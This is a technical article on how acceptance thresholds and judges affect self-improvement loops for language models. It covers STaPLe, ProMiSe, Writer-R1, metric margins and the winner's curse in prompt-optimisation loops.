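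| Qwen, ROUGE-L | 36.5, 38.9, 39.8 | 7.17 | 70.4% | 30.9, 6.5, 6.9 |
| Qwen, judge | 36.2, 38.1, 39.5 | 7.13 | 69.5% | 29.5, 6.5, 7.2 |

Before training, the three models scored 26.9, 30.2 and 30.4 on AlpacaEval, so both versions raised scores by about 9 to 10 points. The largest difference between the tests is in round 3, where Granite scores one point higher with the judge, or about eight of the 805 prompts. Over all nine AlpacaEval comparisons, the judge version averages 0.1 points lower than the ROUGE-L version.

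The second-turn MT-Bench score published for Llama's first round with the judge, 8.08, is almost certainly a misprint. The same row gives 8.13 for the first turn and 7.60 for the average of the two, which requires a second-turn score of about 7.07. The corresponding score with ROUGE-L is 7.11, so the misprint makes the difference between the judge and ROUGE-L look much larger than it is.

In the first round, the judge version accepted 5% to 13% fewer examples than the ROUGE-L version. In the third round, it accepted slightly more for Llama and Qwen and clearly more for Granite. These counts don't show which test is stricter. A lower count can mean more drafts reached the entry threshold or more revisions failed to beat their drafts, and Ramji and colleagues don't separate these two cases. They also don't report how many accepted examples the two versions shared.

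### What the near tie shows

Ramji and colleagues conclude that STaPLe works with different similarity functions, and their results support this for ROUGE-L and the judge model. Concluding that the choice of acceptance test hardly matters would require more evidence. The experiment has no run that accepted revisions at random, a control comparable to the random reward in Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments. Without one, the near tie could mean that both tests are good at finding better revisions, or that training on revisions helps almost regardless of which ones are picked.

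Several results fit the second explanation. Ramji and colleagues also trained a version on the same first-round revisions selected by ROUGE-L, but without the principles. It scored 29.1, 33.0 and 34.5 on AlpacaEval for Llama, Granite and Qwen, 2 to 3 points below the version with principles. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge changed the first-round scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the format of the training examples had roughly ten times the effect of the choice of test.

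Fine-tuning directly on the references left AlpacaEval scores within half a point of the untrained models', but one round of training on the models' own accepted revisions raised scores by 5 to 6 points. So the improvement is unlikely to have come mainly from moving slightly closer to the references. The models may have benefited more from practising how to revise.

The design also limits the test's influence on the outcome. The model is given the reference when it proposes each principle and is told to find one that would make the answer more similar to it, so all 16 revisions are steered toward the reference before either test is applied. Accepting the best of 16 with no required margin over the draft is also lenient. If the draft and its revisions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, at least one revision would outscore the draft 94% of the time (16 times in 17).

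The results may also be similar because both entry thresholds are high. Few open-ended drafts are likely to reach 0.4 on ROUGE-L, since even the human summaries in *References Matter* averaged less than that. If Phi-4 also gave few drafts a 9, both versions revised nearly the same prompts. Ramji and colleagues tried only one threshold for each test, and the results might differ more at lower thresholds.

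All the quality ratings came from other models. If ROUGE-L let through more factual errors than Phi-4 did, the benchmarks would show this only if their judges noticed the errors. The IFEval measurement is especially narrow because Prometheus judged only how well an answer reflected a principle. Many IFEval prompts contain requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, and those checks would have provided evidence independent of any judge.

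A judge that compares a draft and its revision for conciseness can miss a factual error introduced by the revision. In one published example, the prompt asked for a blog post about Japan in less than 300 words. After four rounds with ROUGE-L, Llama wrote a draft of about 318 words, then applied "Conciseness and Clarity" and produced a revision well under the limit. Ramji and colleagues present the revision as a success, although it places the temple Kinkaku-ji in Tokyo and the draft had correctly placed it in Kyoto.

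### The fourth round

Ramji and colleagues ran a fourth round with ROUGE-L only. With grouped principles, the AlpacaEval score fell from 35.7 to 34.9 for Llama and from 39.4 to 38.8 for Granite, and stayed at 39.9 for Qwen. Without grouping, the score fell more for Llama, from 35.6 to 33.4, and for Granite, from 39.8 to 38.4, but rose from 39.8 to 40.2 for Qwen.

Prometheus also compared the ungrouped models' answers with those from the previous round. It rated the newer answers better in 49.4% of cases for Llama, 47.9% for Granite and 60.8% for Qwen. A rate of 50% would mean no change. Granite's IFEval win rate against the original model fell from 71.6% to 67.6%.

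The number of accepted examples still rose for all three ungrouped models, from about 6,300 to 6,600 for Llama, 5,900 to 6,300 for Granite and 7,000 to 7,100 for Qwen. A developer tracking progress by this number would not have seen that two of the models had stopped improving.

The declines look like over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls. Ramji and colleagues don't report whether the models' answers were still getting closer to references outside the training set, which would be needed to confirm this. Repeated fine-tuning on small sets of examples could also have caused the declines. The judge version stopped after three rounds, so it is unknown whether Phi-4 would have prevented them. Granite's score rose by 1.4 points in round 3 with the judge and by 0.7 with ROUGE-L, but one model over one round is weak evidence.

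### A comparison that the judge won clearly

Shi and colleagues used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in STaPLe, and had DeepSeek-V3 write a reference answer for each. They first fine-tuned two models on these references. Each model then wrote five new answers to every prompt, and a test picked the best and the worst. They then trained each model with direct preference optimisation to favour the best answer over the worst.

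They repeated this last stage with different tests. Three versions used BERTScore, a reward model called ArmoRM, and the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, respectively. In the other two, the fine-tuned model judged its own answers, with or without the reference. It compared all ten pairs among the five answers, for a total of 600,000 comparisons per model. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

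| Test used to pick the training pairs | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned on references only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model itself, without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
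| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The judge with a reference beat ROUGE by 17 and 19 points on AlpacaEval and by about 7 on Arena-Hard. The margins of error on Arena-Hard are about 2 to 3 points, so the 7-point leads are probably real, but the judge without a reference beat ROUGE by only 1.7 points on Llama, which may be noise. GPT-4 models graded both benchmarks, so some of the judge's advantage may come from biases that judge models share. The lead is more than twice as large on AlpacaEval as on Arena-Hard, which suggests that neither figure precisely measures how much better the judge is.

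The wording of the judge's prompt probably explains only a small part of why the choice of test mattered so much here and so little in STaPLe. Shi and colleagues' judge had to choose the answer that better followed the instruction, using the reference as an aid, whereas Phi-4 mostly scored closeness to the reference. But Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the answer more similar to the reference. Across 11 judge models and five datasets labelled by people, judges chose correctly 77.7% of the time with this prompt, compared with 79.1% with the prompt about following instructions and 73.7% with the prompt that had no reference. They didn't train a model with the similarity prompt, so these results only show how accurate the judges were.

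The training method is a more likely explanation. STaPLe only trains the model to imitate accepted revisions. Preference optimisation also trains it to avoid rejected answers, so when the test ranks a good paraphrase last, the model learns to avoid that paraphrase. The candidates also differed, because Shi and colleagues' models wrote all five without seeing the reference or a principle derived from it, so the quality of the training data depended more on the test.

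Their results also complicate the idea that word overlap works as a reward when the references are better than the model. DeepSeek-V3's references were clearly better, since fine-tuning on them raised AlpacaEval scores from 25.0 to 53.9 for Llama and from 14.4 to 48.8 for Qwen. Selecting by ROUGE then added only 2 to 3 points on AlpacaEval, though it added about 10 points on Arena-Hard. Perhaps fine-tuning had already taught the models most of what they could learn from the references' wording.

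When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3's references with weaker ones from GPT-4o-mini, Llama's final AlpacaEval score with the reference-guided judge dropped from 73.1 to 44.4, a bigger change than any caused by switching tests. Most of the drop was already present after the initial fine-tuning, when the score was 28.7 instead of 53.9. On Arena-Hard, the final score hardly changed, at 58.3, compared with only 41.7 for the judge without a reference, so even references from a weaker model can make a judge's choices more useful.

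### Cases in which the two tests disagree

A judge can also do worse than word overlap. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained a model with GRPO to write educational explanations and compared the results by Elo rating. The model trained on ROUGE reached 1507, the one trained on a judge's scores 1481, and the one trained on an embedding-based reward 1554, compared with about 1467 for the baseline. By the usual Elo formula, the ROUGE-trained model would beat the judge-trained one only about 54% of the time. The judge's results also varied more between runs, so a single run could have put the two in either order.

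*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) describes a much sharper disagreement, in a loop that revises clinical notes written from transcripts of medical visits. Of 183 notes that went through several rounds, a judge's completeness score rose for 176, while ROUGE-L against the reference note fell for 165. If the loop had required a higher ROUGE-L than the original note's, it would have rejected the final versions of at least 158 of the 176 notes that the judge scored as more complete.

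The cause was that the judge's completeness rubric rewarded listing every fact in the transcript, while the reference notes were selective. Revision lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.031 on average, but a test with no margin rejects any drop, however small. Phi-4 was much less likely to disagree with ROUGE-L in this way because its prompt defined completeness by the reference and discouraged extra information.

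## Setting the acceptance threshold

Every acceptance test needs a cut-off. A strict cut-off rejects some revisions that improved on the draft, and a lenient one accepts some that didn't. Only a score that perfectly separated good revisions from bad ones could avoid both errors, and no commonly used score does that.

### False acceptances and lost improvements

Suppose a model writes 1,000 revisions, and 300 are better than their drafts. A lenient test passes 80% of the better revisions and 30% of the others. It accepts 240 + 210 = 450 revisions (45%), and 53% of those are better. A stricter test passes 50% of the better revisions and 10% of the others. It accepts 150 + 70 = 220 revisions (22%), and 68% of those are better.

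Tightening the test rejects 140 more bad revisions, but also 90 more good ones. The two tests are equally good if accepting a bad revision does 64% as much harm as accepting a good one does good (90/140). Many of the bad revisions may be harmless rewordings, which would favour the lenient test. If they contain new factual errors, the stricter test is probably better.

General-purpose statistics can hide this decision. *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a 2026 guide, mentions Youden's index, which combines sensitivity and specificity. Here the index is the pass rate for better revisions minus the pass rate for the others, so the lenient test scores 0.5 and the stricter one 0.4. But the lenient test makes 270 mistakes in total and the stricter one 220. The rankings differ because the index weights the two pass rates equally, although there are more than twice as many of the other revisions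 as better ones.

### Quantity and variety

The stricter test requires about twice as many prompts to collect the same number of training examples. It can also change which prompts those examples come from. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. If the lenient test accepts 60% of revisions on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones, two thirds of the training data comes from easy prompts. If the stricter test accepts 40% and 4%, that share rises to 91%. The model then trains on few examples from the prompts where it most needs to improve.

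Developers can collect more examples from hard prompts without lowering the threshold. *ReST-RL* (2025) suggests starting new attempts partway through a high-scoring solution, since successful solutions often share patterns.

Raising the threshold also does nothing about lucky guesses. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes a remedy for models that choose between actions such as answering and searching. The method finds action sequences that reliably earn good rewards, then trains on the best run that follows one of them.

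In a loop like STaPLe, the entry threshold also affects the mix of prompts in the training data, because drafts that reach it add nothing to that data. Suppose 70% of drafts on easy prompts reach the threshold, 30% on medium prompts and 5% on hard ones. If the loop then finds an acceptable revision for 60%, 50% and 15% of the remaining drafts, 1,000 prompts of each kind yield about 180, 350 and 140 examples. More than half the data then comes from medium prompts.

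A biased score distorts this mix further. For example, word overlap rejects more good drafts on prompts with many possible answers, such as requests for stories.

### Fixed scores, margins, fractions and votes

A fixed threshold sets a minimum score for revisions but does not compare them with their drafts. If the minimum is 8 out of 10, a revision rated 8 can replace a draft rated 9. Requiring the revision to outscore the draft by a set margin prevents this, but it allows a revision rated 4 to replace a draft rated 2 and enter the training data. A margin is also harder to reach near the top of the scale. If the margin is two points, no revision of a draft rated 9 can pass. A loop that trains on accepted text may therefore need both a minimum score and a margin.

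Another option is to keep a top fraction, such as the best tenth of all candidates. RAFT, a 2023 method, ranks a model's outputs by reward and fine-tunes the model on a high-scoring subset, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Keeping a fixed fraction sets the amount of training data in advance and doesn't depend on how strict the judge is, since adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But it accepts just as many revisions when all of them are bad.

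The threshold can also change during training. In ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model generates a large set of answers in the Grow step. In each Improve step, a scoring function filters the set and the model trains on what remains. One set can serve several Improve steps, as *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) notes, so developers can raise the threshold at each step without generating new answers. The model first learns from many varied answers, then from fewer, higher-scoring ones. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) presents a simpler version of ReST for mathematics and code with a reward of either 0 or 1, which leaves no threshold to tune.

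Requiring agreement among several metrics can improve precision more than tightening a single metric does. Suppose two metrics each perform like the lenient test above, and the loop accepts a revision only if it passes both. If their errors are independent, the pair passes 64% of better revisions and 9% of the others. The loop then accepts 25.5% of all revisions, and 75% of those are better. The strict single test accepted fewer revisions, with lower precision. But if the two metrics always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, and several word-overlap scores used together may make nearly the same mistakes.

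### Separate thresholds in ProMiSe

Some of STaPLe's developers had earlier built ProMiSe, a loop that combined fixed scores with a vote. In *Self-Refinement of Language Models from External Proxy Metrics Feedback*, Ramji, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied it to questions about a document.

The model samples several answers, and the loop picks the one that ranks first on the most metrics. If that answer clears a separate threshold on every metric, the loop returns it. Otherwise the model writes a revision for each of three principles: specificity, faithfulness to the document and relevance to the conversation. The loop picks one revision in the same way and stops if it clears every threshold. If it doesn't, the loop compares it with the current best answer and adds up the weights of the metrics on which the revision does at least as well. The revision becomes the new best answer only if the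 total exceeds a set value.

The fullest version used three ROUGE scores and WeCheck, a model that checks whether an answer is consistent with the document. The thresholds were 0.02 for ROUGE-1 recall against the document, 0.05 for ROUGE-L against the document and against the user's question, and 0.5 for WeCheck. The ROUGE scores shared one vote and WeCheck had the other, and a revision needed a weighted total above 0.5. If the two weights add up to 1, changing them can only switch the rule between requiring both votes, which happens when the weights are equal because one vote gives exactly 0.5, and following the heavier vote.

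A revision that clears every threshold skips the vote, so it can replace an answer with a higher WeCheck score. On a development set, the WeCheck score fell in 277 of the 491 revised answers that Ramji and colleagues list for this version. Some of these may have passed the vote instead, if ROUGE had the heavier weight. The falls seem to matter, because similarity to the human reference answer (also measured by ROUGE-L) rose by 2.2% on average when all three ROUGE scores and WeCheck rose, but dropped by 1.4% when the three ROUGE scores rose and WeCheck fell.

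The choice of metrics also determined how many answers changed. In a sample of 2,551 test questions, ProMiSe changed 131 answers when it used WeCheck alone and 504 when it used all four metrics. GPT-4 preferred the revised answers overall in both cases.

Ramji and colleagues tried WeCheck thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8 and found no clear trend in the final scores, partly because of noise. The first answers, which the threshold can't affect, varied between runs by about as much as the final ones. Comparing each run's final answers with its own first answers shows a modest pattern when WeCheck was the only metric: revision raised the share of the answer's words found in the document by 0.6 points at a threshold of 0.4 and by 1.3 points at 0.8. ROUGE-L against the human reference showed no such gain. A stricter threshold apparently made answers stick more closely to the document without making them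 more like human-written ones.

The experiments also give some evidence on the tradeoff between quality and quantity. Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B-Chat on 8,000 synthetic dialogues with revised answers gave better results on four of five automatic measures than fine-tuning it on 14,000 unrevised dialogues. Results on the fifth were nearly equal. The comparison doesn't isolate quality, because the two sets of dialogues also differed in length and format, and two of the measures rewarded overlap with the document, as the selection metrics did.

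### Stopping scores and revision budgets

When a loop only has to return an answer, a high threshold mainly adds computing time, since the loop can return the best version so far. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, measured how much extra revision helps in such a loop. For each writing request, a model creates a rubric. The writing model's draft is scored against it and revised until the score reaches a threshold or the permitted rounds run out.

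Two models responded to the 1,000 writing requests in WritingBench, and a separate critic model scored their responses from 0 to 1. The critic agrees with human preferences 84% of the time.

| Maximum rounds | LongCat-Flash-Chat | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no revision) | 0.839 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.888 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 7 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.894 | 0.893 |

Three rounds produced about three quarters of LongCat's total gain and 85% of Kimi's. One reason is that few answers use the whole budget. In a related experiment, the models averaged between 0.68 and 2.45 revisions, so raising the limit from five to ten would change only the minority of answers still below the threshold.

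Zhao and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95. Stricter thresholds generally helped, especially for LongCat, which scored 0.861 at 0.70. Their defaults were a threshold of 0.90 and five rounds. If both experiments kept the other setting at its default, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 improved LongCat's score by about 0.03, while allowing ten rounds instead of three improved it by 0.013. Kimi's score changed less at the lower thresholds, perhaps because more of its first drafts met them.

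The sweep covers only revision with the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't show that 0.90 would be a good cut-off for training data. With training data, a stricter threshold removes examples instead of prompting another attempt.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

The same threshold can be stricter with one judge than with another. Zhao and colleagues had several judge models and four human experts score answers from their own small model, Writer-R1-4B. The average score was 0.721 from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 0.720 from Kimi-K2 and 0.708 from the experts, but 0.598 from GLM-5.1. A threshold of 0.7 would be slightly below the average from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi-K2 but well above the average from GLM-5.1.

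Scores also vary between tasks. GLM-5.1 gave the same model an average of 0.663 for writing about education and 0.480 for literature and art. The model may be worse at literature and art, or the judge may score them more strictly. Either way, a single threshold of 0.6 would send most literary drafts back for revision and let many educational ones through.

With word overlap, length alone can decide whether an answer passes. ProMiSe's threshold of 0.05 for ROUGE-L looks very low beside STaPLe's 0.4, but ProMiSe compares a short answer with a whole document. If an answer of $n$ words is copied straight from a document of $m$ words, its score is

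$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{m+n}.$$

To reach 0.05, an answer needs at least 26 words if the document has 1,000 words, and 13 if it has 500, so the threshold works partly as a minimum length. The human answers in one of ProMiSe's datasets averaged 16 words. An answer of that length would fail against the 1,000-word document even if every word came from it. In the version with all four metrics, answers from one model, FLAN-T5-XXL, already averaged 33 words before revision and 36 afterward.

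### How large a difference people notice

A margin is no easier to transfer between metrics than a fixed score, because a one-point difference is large on some metrics and trivial on others. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how far apart two translation systems must score before people agree on which is better. They used human ratings of 6,530 system pairs. For each size of score difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it, counted how often the same system scored higher on both the metric and the human ratings, and fitted a smooth curve to the results.

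The table gives the difference needed for each level of agreement. ChrF counts shared character sequences, while the last three metrics use neural networks to score translations.

| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0–100) | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| ChrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
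| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

A one-point gain is thus strong evidence of improvement on CometKiwi but only a little better than a guess on BLEU. No margin makes BLEU 90% reliable, so a developer who needs that level has to use a different metric. These figures are approximate. The fitted curve puts 80% agreement at a gain of 2.34 BLEU points, but the data before fitting put it at about 3.5.

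A gain of 2 BLEU points between two systems matched human judgement about 90% of the time when one was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built them. This is mildly encouraging for self-improvement loops, because a revision usually resembles its draft.

Still, none of these values can be used directly as an improvement margin. They apply to averages over many sentences, not to single texts. Kocmi and colleagues also lacked the data to check whether a one-point gain means the same at 20 BLEU as at 60, which matters in a loop whose drafts range from poor to good. Almost none of the systems they studied were large language models.

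### Calibrating on human comparisons

Developers can adapt this method to single revisions by having people judge them. They first take a few hundred pairs of drafts and revisions from the loop, including revisions the current test would reject. People then compare each pair in random order, without seeing the scores or knowing which text is the revision. The judges need to be able to call a tie, which counts as "not better" because accepting a tied revision gains nothing.

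Next, the developers compute the acceptance rate and precision (the share of accepted revisions that are better) at every margin, and plot one against the other. The table shows three points on such a curve for 400 invented pairs, in 120 of which the revision is better. The first two margins behave like the lenient and strict tests above. The last three columns give the net value when each better revision accepted counts as +1 and each false acceptance counts as −0.5, −1 or −3.

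| Margin | Accepted | Better | Precision | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1 | Cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 180 (45%) | 96 | 53% | **54** | 12 | −156 |
| At least 1 | 88 (22%) | 60 | 68% | 46 | **32** | −24 |
| At least 2 | 38 (9.5%) | 30 | 79% | 26 | 22 | **6** |

The best margin changes with the cost of a mistake. In general, if a better revision is worth $B$ and a false acceptance costs $C$, accepting a group of revisions pays off when the share that are better exceeds

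$$\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The required share of better revisions applies only to the revisions that a looser margin would add. Lowering the margin from 1 to "above 0" adds 92 revisions, of which only 36 (39%) are better. If the two outcomes matter equally, the required share is 50%, so the developers should keep the margin at 1. Judging by the whole accepted set would have led them to lower the margin, because its overall precision is 53%.

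Nobody knows exactly how much harm one bad training example does, but a rough range is often enough. A summarisation team might decide that a clumsy sentence does little harm and an invented fact does a lot. It would then make sense to ask the human raters about factual errors separately, because a revision can read better overall and still introduce one.

Strict margins are the hardest to calibrate because few pairs reach them. If 30 of the 38 revisions that reach a margin are better, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 89%. Developers can narrow this range by collecting extra high-scoring pairs, but they should give those pairs less weight when estimating the overall acceptance rate. They should also check the chosen margin on held-out pairs and allow for sampling noise in the scores.

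The calibration goes out of date as the model improves. Suppose the share of better revisions falls from 30% to 10%, while the judge, the thresholds and the pass rates for good and bad revisions stay the same. Precision drops from 53% to 23% for the lenient test and from 68% to 36% for the strict one. Training may also change the pass rates, because the model learns to write what the test accepts. Developers therefore need fresh human comparisons after each substantial round of training, and after any change to the judge, its prompt or the mix of tasks.

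## Why the gains a loop reports are too large

A loop can overstate its progress even when its score has no bias. Exact-match accuracy, for example, doesn't favour long answers or a particular style. But accuracy on a small set of questions depends partly on which questions are in the set, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep a lucky one. That candidate will usually score lower on new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

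Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops that repeatedly rewrite an instruction and score each version on a small set of questions. Loops such as STaPLe score single answers instead, so we can only infer that the findings apply to them.

### How luck enters the score

Suppose the current instruction and a rewrite are both tried on the same $n$ questions. A question counts +1 if only the rewrite gets it right, −1 if only the current instruction does, and 0 otherwise. The measured gain is the average of these values. If the two instructions differ on about a tenth of the questions, the variance $v$ of a single question's value is about 0.1, and the random error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of

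$$e = \sqrt{v/n}.$$

That is 7.9 percentage points with 16 questions and 2.0 with 256.

For one rewrite picked in advance, the error in its score is as likely to be negative as positive. Picking the highest-scoring of several rewrites makes a positive error more likely. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 averages 1.77.

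Only part of the error affects which rewrite wins. If the current instruction happens to do badly on the set, all the rewrites look better by the same amount. In Hu and Tang's runs, the part that differed between rewrites made up roughly half the variance. Call its variance $e_w^2$, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects. The measured gain of the best of four then exceeds its true gain by an average of

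$$1.03 \cdot \frac{e_w^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e_w^2}}.$$

When $v = 0.1$, half of which is specific to each rewrite, and $s = 3$ points, the excess is 5.1 points with 16 questions and 0.6 points with 256.

Accepting only rewrites with a positive measured gain inflates the reported gains further. For example, a rewrite that is truly 7.9 points worse than the current instruction will still outscore it on a 16-question test about 16% of the time. When it does, it will look about 4 points better on average.

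### A threshold that allows for noise

A loop could correct for this overestimate by accepting a rewrite only if its expected true gain, given its measured gain, is positive. Calculating that expectation requires the mean $m$ and spread $s$ of the proposed rewrites' true effects. If most rewrites do harm, $m$ is negative.

Assume that true effects and errors are normally distributed and that each rewrite's error is independent of the others. For a measured gain $g$, the expected true gain is

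$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(g - m).$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences. When the noise is large, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate stays near $m$, whatever the loop measured. Requiring the expression to be positive and solving for $g$ gives

$$g > m - m\,\frac{s^2+e^2}{s^2} = -\frac{m\,e^2}{s^2}.$$

The table applies this with $v = 0.1$, $m = -2$ points and $s = 3$ points. The last column shows what to expect from a rewrite that scores 18.75 points higher than the current instruction, which is three more right answers on 16 questions.

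| Questions | Noise $e$ | Share of variation that is real | Threshold | Expected true gain if measured gain is 18.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 | 13% | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 70% | 0.9 | 12.5 |

The two thresholds look very different, but both require the rewrite to get at least three more questions right than the current instruction. This is because multiplying the threshold by $n$ gives $-mv/s^2$, which doesn't depend on $n$ and here equals 2.2 questions. A loop with no improvement margin, which Hu and Tang call greedy, accepts a rewrite that leads by one question.

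Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which matches the formula only if $m = 0$. In that case the average proposal makes no difference, so any measured gain, however noisy, is some evidence of a real one. If $m$ is negative, the average proposal is harmful, and a small measured gain more often comes from a harmful rewrite that scored well by chance. If $m$ is positive, the loop should accept some rewrites that score slightly lower than the current instruction.

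The right threshold can therefore change during a run. In one of Hu and Tang's pilots, the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction had a mean effect of +5.6 points and a spread of 8.6. Later rewrites had a mean effect of −9.4 points and a spread of 7.1. With $v = 0.1$ and 16 questions, the threshold would start at −4.7 points and rise to 11.7.

The formula is optimal for a single decision when $m$ and $s$ are known. Estimating them requires a pilot run with a large evaluation set. When the candidates' measured gains share an error, a fuller version also accounts for their average gain, because if four rewrites all look better, the current instruction may just have scored low by chance.

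### How many rewrites helped

To estimate the true effects, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on their 600 held-out questions. The main models were the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, each rewriting its own instruction. The tasks were to sort questions by the type of answer required (TREC), sort bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The starting instructions were bare, such as "Classify the question."

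On TREC, 75% to 100% of first rewrites helped. Only 4% to 39% of later proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average one lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A proposer with 14 billion parameters did little better. When rewrites were scored on 16 questions, the best rewrite's real advantage over its group's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

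### Reported and real gains over whole runs

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, and wrote down its hypotheses and tests beforehand. It used new held-out questions and eight random seeds per setting. In each generation, the model saw four examples of its mistakes. These now came from a separate pool, so that enlarging the selection set changed only the evaluation. The table gives results for greedy loops after 20 generations, in percentage points.

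| Model and task | Held-out gain with 16, 64, 256 questions | Inflation with 16, 64, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7, 18.5, 24.2 | 17.3, 8.0, 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0, 19.8, 20.4 | 16.6, 5.4, 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6, 0.0, −0.5 | 13.2, 5.3, 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5, −1.1, 3.1 | 19.6, 12.2, 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. This drop in inflation was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

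A larger selection set increased held-out gains on TREC but not on GSM8K, probably because the GSM8K loops had few real improvements to find. More accurate scoring can't help much when nearly all the candidates are poor, and no version in those loops gained more than 3.1 points.

The same pattern appeared when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the loops reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, they reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, so this evidence is weaker than the planned study's.

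### Inflated scores and good choices

A loop can choose well even when the winning score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the winner's curse in randomised experiments, points out that the loss from choosing the wrong option depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. If luck adds ten points to the best candidate's score, the loop still picks that candidate.

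GEPA is a tool that builds up a pool of instructions and returns the one with the highest validation score. Hu and Tang ran it on TREC with the same evaluation budget and either 16 or 256 validation questions. With 16 questions, the reported gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5. With 256, the reported gain was 17.0 and the real gain was 19.0. The small set greatly overstated the gain but produced an almost equally good instruction, probably because scoring each candidate on fewer questions let GEPA collect 91 candidates instead of 9.

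MIPROv2, another tool, gave a different result. It chose from nearly the same proposed instructions whichever validation set it used, so the small set didn't let it search more widely. On TREC, its real gain was 5.8 points with 16 validation questions and 11.4 with 256.

### Stricter rules and the lock-in hypothesis

A stricter acceptance rule helped for single decisions on new questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. A rule based on the noise threshold, with $m$ and $s$ from a pilot, did 0.77 points better than greedy, mainly because it accepted in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Of the rewrites it accepted, 59% were still harmful, about the same share as with greedy acceptance.

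None of the rules that Hu and Tang tested beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the pilot-based rule finished an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval for the difference from −4.3 to +0.1. A rule that picked a rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance.

The third rule was McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that the model answers correctly under exactly one of the two instructions. It tests whether the rewrite's wins on those questions outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain. At the 5% level, a rewrite needs at least five more wins than losses. With 16 questions, the loops accepted three rewrites in 32 runs and missed more than half of the gain available on TREC.

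Hu and Tang suggest that better single decisions didn't add up to better runs because of a mechanism they call lock-in. Most loops reuse the same questions in every generation, so an instruction accepted because of a lucky score keeps that score. Suppose the current instruction is right 60% of the time in general but got 12 of the 16 selection questions right, or 75%. A rewrite that is right 70% of the time would typically get about 11 right, and the loop would reject it. The current instruction's inflated score acts as a hidden improvement margin, which makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

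The mechanism depends on later rewrites not sharing the same luck. They may share some of it, because the model gives many of the same answers with a rewrite as with the instruction it came from.

The statistical model matches the measured overstatement in the first generation, when no earlier choice has affected the current score. With 16 questions, accepted rewrites overstated their gains by 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. When the loop had already selected the current instruction on those questions, the overstatement was 5.2 points, while the model, which assumes new questions, predicted 9.7. The loop accepted almost no rewrites late in a run, although 14% of those proposed then had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points. Those gains are small enough to be measurement error, so it is unclear whether lock-in makes the loop miss any real improvements.

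Drawing new questions in each generation would prevent lock-in but also remove the hidden margin. Suppose every rewrite is 2 points worse than the current instruction, and the loop tests one rewrite per generation on 16 new questions. The loop would accept about 40% of the rewrites and lose 0.8 points per generation on average, even though every accepted rewrite would look like a gain.

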